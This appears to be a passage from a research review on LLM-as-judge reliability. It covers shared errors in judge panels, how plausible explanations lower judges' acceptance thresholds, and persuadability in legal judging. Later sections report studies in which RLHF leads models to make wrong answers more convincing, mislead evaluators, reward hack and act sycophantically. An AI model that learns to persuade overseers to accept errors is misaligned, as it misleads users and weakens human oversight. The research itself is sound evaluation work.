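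| Panel size | All wrong, and so the floor for accept-or-reject verdicts | Floor if s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 0.004% |

By the same formula, a unanimous panel of four is right about 92% of the time when its members can only accept or reject an answer, and 99.5% of the time when they can give different wrong answers. A developer can recover some of this benefit by having the judges solve the problem themselves and comparing their answers with the one under review, because a wrong answer then passes unanimously only if every judge reaches it too.

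Liu found that s varies between subjects. When all four models on a panel agreed, they were right on 99.5% of MATH-500 problems, but on only 76.9% in GPQA and 70.2% in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. In some of the shared GPQA errors, every model had followed the same textbook habit, such as giving a quantity in its usual unit when the question required a different one.

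On average, the predicted floor was within 0.9 points of the measured one. The largest error was on the olympiad problems, where the formula predicted 2.2% and the measured floor was 4.0%. Because the formula relies on the average pairwise correlation, it can underestimate how often judges fail together, as the three-judge example shows, especially in larger panels.

Separate solving also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, and code can be compared too. Liu ran the programs on the same inputs and checked whether their outputs matched. When every program in the panel gave the same outputs, 95.2% passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed. Research reports and summaries have no obvious equivalent check, since two good ones can have little in common.

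### When a shared rule hides the evidence

A debt covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, for instance that a company's debt must stay below four times its earnings. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports by US companies for covenants with a numerical limit. All four received the same prompt and read passages selected by fixed keyword rules. A program then discarded any finding that failed certain checks.

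The models gave the same overall answer on about 89% of the reports. To check their accuracy, Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, and personally settled the ten cases where those two disagreed. The four original models were right in 138 of the 140 reports where they all found a covenant, and wrong in 16 of the 220 where they all found none. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses found in another check, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

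All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared:

- In eight reports, the covenant was of a kind that Gun's definition included but the prompt did not ask for.
- In five, the keyword rules had not selected the passage.
- In two, the report gave the limit as a formula, which the program did not count as a number.
- In one, all four models found the covenant, but the program discarded their quotations because the original sentence ran across a page break.

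Half of these misses therefore occurred because the prompt was narrower than the scoring definition. If only the plainest type of covenant counts, the error rate among unanimous negatives falls to about 1%. The readers were also LLMs, so they may share errors of their own. Still, the explanations for the 16 misses are specific enough to check. A more capable model following the same rules would have missed most of these covenants too. All four models gave a negative for about one in eight reports with a covenant, so none of them could find more than about 88% of these reports under this pipeline.

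Gun also changed one shared rule to see whether the models' agreement would change. Counting covenants in loan documents attached to the reports, as well as in the main text, raised the share of reports marked positive by 2.6 to 3.0 points for every model. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The new rule mattered for research because it reduced the apparent growth in covenant disclosure since the early 2000s from about 13 points to under 8. A company that sent only disagreements to human reviewers would have had almost no sign that the original rule was missing covenants in the attached documents.

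*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of shared weakness. It tested 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, but when the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, and the others were the wrong rule or did not exist.

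These scores suggest that a panel drawn from these models would often have few good answers to choose from, but we cannot determine β for written answers from them, because 15 weak models could fail on different questions. The answers could also look better than they were. Manrique and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between the answers' relevance to the question and their correctness. The comparison appears to be across the 15 models, too few to establish that more relevant answers are less correct, but it gives no support for treating relevance as a sign of correctness. A panel without the legal texts would have little besides relevance to judge by, and each judge would see the same relevant-sounding answer.

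### Errors that the judges' scores cannot reveal

If every judge gives a response 8 out of 10, perhaps it deserves an 8. Or perhaps it deserves a 5 and every judge overrates it by 3 points because it is long. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this problem is general. They write each judge's score as

score = true quality + the judge's usual offset for that prompt + error.

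Adding a pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so no one can tell from the scores alone which split between quality and error is true. The pattern can be any that averages zero over the responses, such as a bonus for long answers and a penalty for short ones. The *VoirDire* result is similar.

Disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they do not share. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance C and a separate part with variance U. For k judges, the panel's average score then has an error variance of C + U/k, while the expected disagreement is U(k − 1)/k. Two panels of nine judges show how far these can come apart:

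| | Shared variance C | Separate variance U | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges that mostly share their errors | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Judges that mostly err separately | 0.25 | 9 | 8.0 | 1.25 |

The judges in the bottom row disagree nine times as much, but their average is far more accurate.

Shared errors do more damage when a system searches for responses that score well. If it generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, it favours responses that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the expected overstatement from this selection is at most √(2v log K), where v limits the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that bound by 73%. Adding judges reduces the part of v that comes from separate errors, but not the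 part that comes from shared ones.

Statistical methods can get around the proof only by adding an assumption, which may be false. Gun fitted the Dawid–Skene method to the covenant data. Because the method assumes that the models err independently, it estimated the chance that a unanimous negative was wrong at less than 1 in 10,000. Reading the reports suggested that the chance was about 1 in 20. Contradictions among verdicts can expose some errors without labels, but judges that consistently make the same mistake may not contradict themselves or each other.

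The alternative is outside evidence about quality, which can also be faulty. If a developer measures the judges against one stronger model, that model's random errors look like errors shared by every judge. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because any mistake they share with the panel would stay hidden.

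If nobody reviews a panel's unanimous verdicts, the most direct remedy is to check a random sample of them against the source material. The sample has to be fairly large. Gun checked 120 unanimous negatives that had no loan documents attached and found no covenants of the plainest type, but the true rate of such covenants in that group could have been as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong takes about 300 checks with no errors.

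## How a plausible explanation changes a judge's verdict

Many answers given to an LLM judge include a justification, such as the steps of a calculation or a paragraph defending the conclusion. The justification can help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, for instance by revealing a false step. It can also make the judge more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Either effect can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so researchers have to track verdicts on right and wrong answers separately to distinguish the two effects.

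### Discriminability and the acceptance threshold

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how people detect faint lights and sounds. Someone who reports every real signal may have sharp senses, or may just say yes a lot. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. For a judge, the theory assumes that each answer has some level of apparent support, and that the judge accepts the answer if this support exceeds a threshold. Support follows one bell curve for correct answers and another, usually with a lower average, for wrong ones. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width.

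Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right from wrong. The acceptance threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. It is 0 for a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often and negative for one that leans towards acceptance. In terms of the two rates,

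d' = z(true-positive rate) + z(true-negative rate)

c = ½ [z(true-negative rate) − z(true-positive rate)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

The invented judge from the earlier sections accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.39 and a c of −0.95. If half the answers are correct, it is right 67.5% of the time. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise that to 76%, the highest accuracy any threshold could give. The accuracy ceiling for a judge with a given d' is Φ(d'/2) when half the answers are correct, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A stricter or more lenient prompt can bring a judge closer to this ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires a higher d'.

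*Judging the Judges* (2024) used a cruder version of the same idea. It assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise accepts the answer with a second probability, which was well above one half for most of the judges tested. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applied the full theory to language models. It found that a standard calibration score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, cannot distinguish models that differ in d' and c.

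### The same answers with and without explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how explanations affect judges. For its benchmark, JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judge models then saw each image, question and answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The upper two counted as acceptance.

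Each answer stayed the same while the text that came with it changed:

- In the baseline there was no explanation.
- The plain explanation was a paragraph that GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards to support the answer.
- The original reasoning was what GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering.
- The persuasive explanations rewrote that reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, with two versions of each.
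- One control text sounded like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question.
- The other control was genuine reasoning about a different question.

The rates below are averages over the 14 judges, and d' and c are calculated from those averages.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 42.4% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
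| Plain explanation | 87.4% | 29.7% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Original reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive explanation | 87.4% | 29.9% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty control text | 74.9% | 45.5% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning about another question | 46.0% | 74.5% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Without an explanation, z is 0.729 for right answers and −0.192 for wrong ones. Discriminability (d') is the sum of these values, 0.54, and the threshold (c) is (−0.192 − 0.729)/2, or −0.46. With a plain explanation, the z values are 1.145 and −0.533, so d' is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The explanation therefore moved the threshold 0.38 standard deviations towards acceptance but raised discriminability by less than 0.1.

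Cai and colleagues also calculated both measures for each judge before averaging and got similar results. With plain explanations, the threshold c fell by 0.39 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50) and discriminability d' rose by 0.04 (interval −0.16 to +0.26). The threshold shift is therefore well established, but a modest gain or loss in discriminability remains possible.

In the controls, empty text moved the threshold slightly towards rejection, so the presence of an explanation alone did not make the judges more likely to accept an answer. Reasoning about another question moved the threshold much further towards rejection, and the judges then rejected more than half of the right answers. They evidently responded to whether the explanation supported the answer, but were much worse at detecting whether the explanation fitted the image.

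Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer in 36 to 39% of cases after seeing a plausible explanation. With the empty text instead, it did so in 10% of cases, a rough indication of how often verdicts change for unrelated reasons.

Cai and colleagues describe the effect as a lower threshold for accepting an answer. The results would look the same if the threshold stayed fixed and the explanation made every answer look better supported, because both would change c by the same amount.

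### Why accuracy hardly fell

Average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, which understates how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, for a net loss of about 3 correct verdicts in 180. The judge Gemma 3 27B became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

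If the set were easier, with nine in ten answers correct, and the two rates stayed the same, plain explanations would raise the judges' average accuracy from 73% to 82%, even though the judges would catch fewer errors.

Explanations change a benchmark score much more than they change the judges' accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini's true score on these questions was 46.7%. The judges accepted 66.5% of its answers without explanations and 78.3% with plain explanations, so adding explanations would raise a model's score by about 12 points even if its answers stayed the same. The correction formula cannot fix this if the judge's error rates were measured on answers without explanations. Applied to the 78.3%, it gives an impossible true score of 108%.

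### Rhetoric and resistance

Explanations written to persuade swayed the judges no more than plain ones. The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 points with persuasive explanations and by 12.7 with plain ones. Three models rated how much rhetoric each text contained, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the size of the fall. The most effective techniques also differed between judges. But every persuasive text was a rewrite of the same reasoning in 80 to 100 words, and none was tuned to a particular judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a determined persuader could achieve.

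The effect of seeing an explanation varied far more between judges than between explanations. The eight open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, and the rate for four of the six proprietary models fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

These two resisted in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold moved slightly towards rejection, by the same amount for the empty text as for the real explanations, so the supporting content seems to have had no effect. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d' rising by 0.22 to 0.50, but its d' also rose by 0.29 with the empty text. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered the average judge's rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Gemini 3.1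 Pro's rate fell by only 1.7 points and Luna's by 4.2, or five answers out of 120.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong ones. The judges correctly answered 93% of a separate set of easy questions themselves. On these questions, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when they had no explanation and 77% when they had a persuasive one.

More reasoning might have helped further, but the main experiment ran the proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting available. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking, but with reasoning switched off it answered only 58.9% of them correctly. When six of the open models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 11 points out of 100, compared with 14 without written reasoning. Nobody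 has run the equivalent test on JUPE with a leading model thinking at full length.

### Warnings and solving first

Cai and colleagues tried five defences on ten of the judges. Each defence was a single sentence added to the prompt. The table shows average results for three of the defences, again with d' and c calculated from the averages. In the last three rows, the judges also saw a persuasive explanation.

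| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 77.5% | 40.2% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive explanation, no defence | 88.7% | 24.4% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Told to be conservative about accepting | 85.7% | 30.4% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Told to find its own answer first | 86.7% | 27.5% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Warned that the explanation may bias it | 88.3% | 25.3% | 0.53 | −0.93 |

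Asking the judges to be cautious worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost to the explanations. About three quarters of that gain came from two judges, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, which also rejected correct answers more often, by about 15 points. The other eight judges gained an average of 2 points. The instruction mostly moved the threshold for accepting an answer part of the way back, as one would expect from a request for caution.

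Telling the judge to solve the problem first didn't raise discriminability, though it should help to have a solution to compare the answer with. This was a weak test, because the prompt told the judge to determine its own answer and then output only the letter of its verdict, which left no room to write out a solution. When the judge can't solve the problem, its own solution can even make its verdicts worse, as GPT-4o's did in the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues.

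If plausible explanations make a judge more lenient but no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, a developer whose judge gives graded scores could compensate by raising the cutoff for acceptance. Setting that cutoff would require labelled answers with explanations like those the judge will evaluate, because a cutoff set on one model's explanations may be wrong for another's.

### Does the same happen with text?

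In JUPE the explanation is text and the evidence is an image, so a judge that relies too heavily on text will neglect the evidence. The judges did use the images to some extent, since replacing them with blanks lowered d' in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. An explanation can be more useful when everything is text, because a judge can spot a wrong step in a calculation by reading it but can't tell from a description of a chart that the chart looks different. Explanations might therefore improve discriminability in text-only tasks, even though they barely changed it with images.

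The closest text-only counterpart, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), has messier results. Ten models judged short factual and mathematical answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, of which Qwen3 8B had answered 23.2% correctly. Each cell shows the figure without the reasoning, then with it. The last four columns are calculated from the paper's error counts.

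| Judge | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.2% / 33.2% | 84.5% / 95.7% | 50.3% / 14.3% | 1.02 / 0.65 | −0.50 / −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% / 76.2% | 91.4% / 75.0% | 54.9% / 76.6% | 1.49 / 1.40 | −0.62 / 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% / 84.0% | 90.5% / 56.0% | 71.4% / 92.4% | 1.88 / 1.59 | −0.37 / 0.64 |

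The reasoning affected the weak judge in the same way as explanations did in JUPE, but more strongly. The two stronger judges became more accurate, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. But d' did not rise for either strong judge. Their thresholds moved towards rejection, which improves accuracy on a set where more than three quarters of the answers are wrong. Reading doubtful reasoning may only have made these judges more likely to reject any answer, whether right or wrong.

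That suspicion disappeared when a better model wrote the answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions, all six judges accepted far more of its wrong answers once they saw its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 88% of the wrong answers without the reasoning but only 37% with it, and its d' fell from 2.59 to 0.42. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks highly plausible even when its answer is wrong. The result comes from one dataset and one model's reasoning, and the drop is far larger than any in JUPE, so it needs to be replicated.

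Explanations also misled the weaker judges on maths, even though the steps can be checked from the text. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong solutions to competition problems, Qwen3 14B rejected 66% of the wrong answers when it was not shown the solution's reasoning and 13% when it was. GPT-4o's rate fell from 99% to 91%. The judges in this study had to give their verdicts without writing out any reasoning of their own. They were also asked whether they were certain that an answer was correct, which is a stricter question than whether it is probably correct.

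Other text-only studies point the same way, with different set-ups:

- In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to wrong maths solutions without changing the mathematics. All 14 judges tended to give them higher scores. GPT-4o resisted best, and its scores still rose by up to 4.2%.
- *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of reasoning and asked judges to find the faults. When o4-mini missed one, its own explanation typically affirmed that the step followed. When it caught one, it usually pointed to a specific contradiction.
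- *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept a false answer fixed and changed only the wording of the tool output that served as evidence. Judges accepted the false answer in all 90 trials with misleading wording and in none of the 90 with clear wording.

In that last study the evidence itself was misleading, so a careful reader might have made the same mistake. On 46 similar answers, asking the judge a better question did not reduce false acceptance, supplying the missing facts reduced it only partly, and doing both eliminated it.

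One plausible mechanism is that a judge checks an argument using only the reasoning and examples the argument supplies. In at least 89% of wrong acceptances on a set of grid puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge adopted the proposed rule, reran the proposer's examples and never tried the rule on the grid that mattered.

These studies make it likely that explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers in text as well as with images. In JUPE, the threshold moved and discriminability stayed the same, but this pattern does not hold in text, where the threshold has moved in both directions and discriminability has sometimes fallen sharply.

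### A judge must be open to good arguments

Hiding explanations is the surest way to stop them from misleading a judge, but it can also leave the judge's mistakes uncorrected. A judge may reject a right answer because it has overlooked something, and an explanation may be the only way to point this out. Courts face the same difficulty, because a fair hearing requires that either side be able to persuade the judge, yet the verdict should not depend on who has the better advocate.

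Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how persuadable LLMs are when judging legal cases. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither outcome was plainly wrong. Four models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups (models with different reasoning settings) then read the facts and one argument from each side, always written by different models, and decided the case.

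Because each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, every advocate should win half the time against any other if arguments make no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. It is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the 20 set-ups scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58 to 70% of the time. In the most uneven pairing for each judge, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

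A low score can reflect either good judgment or an inability to tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. In a follow-up test, reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had decided by coin toss. The larger Gemini model changed its decision in 11%.

A further test gave each judge only the argument against its unaided decision. GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82% of trials and Gemini in 7 to 11%, depending on its reasoning budget. So Gemini's relatively low persuadability probably reflects its own assessment of the case, while GPT-5-nano's probably reflects an inability to compare arguments. The way the argument is presented also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget switched in 11% of trials when it read the case afresh, but in 55% when the same argument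 came as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user.

Some of the persuasion may have been legitimate. When two copies of the same advocate model argued against each other, the copy that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups. The advantage was small and statistically clear in only one match-up, but a good judge should give better legal content a consistent edge. The cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining influence was legitimate.

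Where ground truth exists, d' can show whether a judge's openness to argument is useful. It is useful if explanations persuade the judge more readily when the answer is right than when it is wrong. In JUPE, explanations were about equally persuasive in both cases, so the judges' increased willingness to accept right answers was no sign that they had learned anything from the explanations.

Tu and colleagues point out that checking every step of an argument can demand more knowledge than judging its conclusion, so the judges that most need an explanation may be the least able to assess it. They also note that flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. A judge that rejects such an answer makes a mistake if it is marking final answers, but not if it is marking proofs.

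The writer of the explanation matters as well as the judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures error verifiability, the degree to which a justification helps readers tell whether an answer is right, by comparing their verdicts with and without the justification.

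## Whether a justification exposes an error or hides it

A justification can be good in several unrelated ways. Suppose a model answers that 91 is a prime number, which is wrong because 91 = 7 × 13. The model tested 2, 3 and 5, found that none of them divides 91, and stopped there. The justifications it could give differ in five properties:

- **Persuasive:** it makes a reader more willing to accept the answer. "Published tables of primes include 91" might do that, although it is false.
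- **True in its claims:** every statement offered in support is correct. "91 is odd and its digits add up to 10" is true, but does little to show that 91 is prime.
- **Logically valid:** if the claims are true, the answer must be right. "None of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 91, and any number from 2 to 120 that passes this test is prime" is valid, but the claim about 7 is false.
- **Faithful:** it reports what actually produced the answer. "I tested 2, 3 and 5 and stopped" is faithful, but the argument is invalid because it skips 7.
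- **Useful for spotting an error:** it helps a reader notice that the answer is wrong. The valid argument does this despite being false and unfaithful, because it tells the reader which four divisions to check.

An argument for a wrong answer must contain a false claim, a logical gap or both, because a valid argument from true claims always reaches a true conclusion. Whether a reader finds the flaw depends on where it is and what the reader knows. For example, most people can catch a mistake in dividing 91 by 7, but few can check a claim about a document they have never seen.

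Research on explanations often uses a coarser division. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates plausibility, faithfulness and utility, and points out that a readable, persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

### Measuring whether errors show

The last of these properties is the error verifiability that *Justified or Just Convincing?* measures. Raters, either people or LLMs, judge answers with and without justifications, and the researchers calculate how often the verdict with the justification is correct in four groups of answers:

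| | Verdict without the justification was correct | Verdict without the justification was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | Share accepted | Share accepted |
| Wrong answers | Share rejected | Share rejected |

The balanced score, v_bal, is the average of the four shares. Like balanced accuracy, it gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater that accepts everything scores 0.5. So does a rater that tosses a coin, or one that ignores the justification and repeats the earlier verdict.

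The raters were three small models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For a human comparison, 19 students each judged answers to competition maths problems, eight with a justification and eight without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure is based on about 150 verdicts, so the drop could be due to chance, but a large benefit from justifications is unlikely.

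The small models seemed to benefit far more, with accuracy rising from 55.0% to 84.8%. Much of that gain may come from the selection of the 40 answers, which the researchers picked so that quick LLM verdicts without a justification would be wrong about half the time. When the same models could reason briefly first, they were right 85.0% of the time without any justification.

In the main experiments, the raters could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning when they saw only the answer, but had to reply immediately when they also saw the justification. The researchers chose this combination because it agreed best with the students' verdicts (a kappa of about 0.5 in both conditions). A rater that accepted a bad justification may therefore have done so partly because it could not write out any reasoning before replying.

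### Errors are harder to spot in more accurate models

The researchers scored seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The results below are for MMLU. The last two columns show how often raters rejected wrong answers after reading the justification.

| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Rejected, if the rater had accepted the answer alone | Rejected, if the rater had rejected the answer alone |
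| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

When raters had correctly rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, they accepted it 72.5% of the time once they saw the justification, compared with 15.6% for OLMo 2. The other benchmarks mostly showed the same tendency, but on competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick was 90.3% accurate and also had the highest v_bal (0.833).

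Some of the lowest scores are based on very few answers. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves about three wrong answers to divide between two groups. It got about 33 wrong on MMLU, so that result is more reliable.

The comparison also has a selection problem. A strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where raters would struggle to spot an error whatever justification they read. Faulty answer keys also distort the comparison, because a rater who accepts a correct answer that the key marks wrong appears to have been fooled. To isolate the effect of the justifications, researchers would need to pair the same wrong answers with justifications from different models.

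### Why training on approval can hide errors

The same study compared Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the response in each pair that people or another model preferred. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Tulu's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, but its v_bal fell from 0.854 to 0.823. Among the wrong answers that had fooled raters without a justification, the share that raters rejected when they saw a justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

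On the other three benchmarks in this comparison, v_bal rose for both models. The averages are mixed overall, but the four-group results are consistent. After DPO, raters rejected fewer wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons (two models, four benchmarks and two groups of wrong answers). They also accepted more right answers in 14 of the 16 comparisons for those. DPO therefore seems to have made the justifications more convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, much as explanations lowered the judges' acceptance threshold in JUPE. The researchers suggest that greater fluency removed cues to the errors. The selection problem applies here too, since the wrong answers left after training were probably harder to spot.

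In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns to predict people's ratings of responses. If the raters approve some wrong answers, the language model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

A model can raise its approval rate by answering more accurately or by persuading raters to accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose half of its answers are correct, and raters accept 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is then 77.5%. Raising accuracy by 10 points lifts approval to 81%. Persuading raters to accept 67% of the wrong answers instead of 60% has the same effect, and may be easier to learn.

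*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related mechanism. If people prefer responses that match their own premises, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself. Training a language model on that reward then makes it agree more often with false premises.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes errors more convincing to people. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments or one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs tended to write only a few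 simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Training reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
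| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programs became harder to read but were more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

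When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The three-minute time limit probably enlarged the effect on the question-answering task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time, so the evaluators had to rely on the argument.

A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these results. They found major bugs in the code that they say made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the intended task). When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the figures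 in the table are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A justification that palters can hide an error even though every claim in it is true.

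### How people use explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations on 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages and explained whether each claim was true, and it was right about 78% of them. The table shows how accurate people were when ChatGPT's explanation was right and when it was wrong.

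| Shown with the claim | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about as well with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw neither.

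Which aid is best depends on how often the model is right. Based on the figures in the table, the explanation gives higher average accuracy than the passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and higher than the two-sided arguments if the model is right more than about 60%. These cut-offs are rough because the groups were small. They suggest that as models improve, a one-sided explanation will increasingly give the best average accuracy, although people will still miss most of the model's remaining errors.

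In 41% of the cases where people caught a wrong explanation, they noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, so this way of catching errors may also become less effective.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar study with a newer model and harder questions. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems themselves. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. Everyone judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

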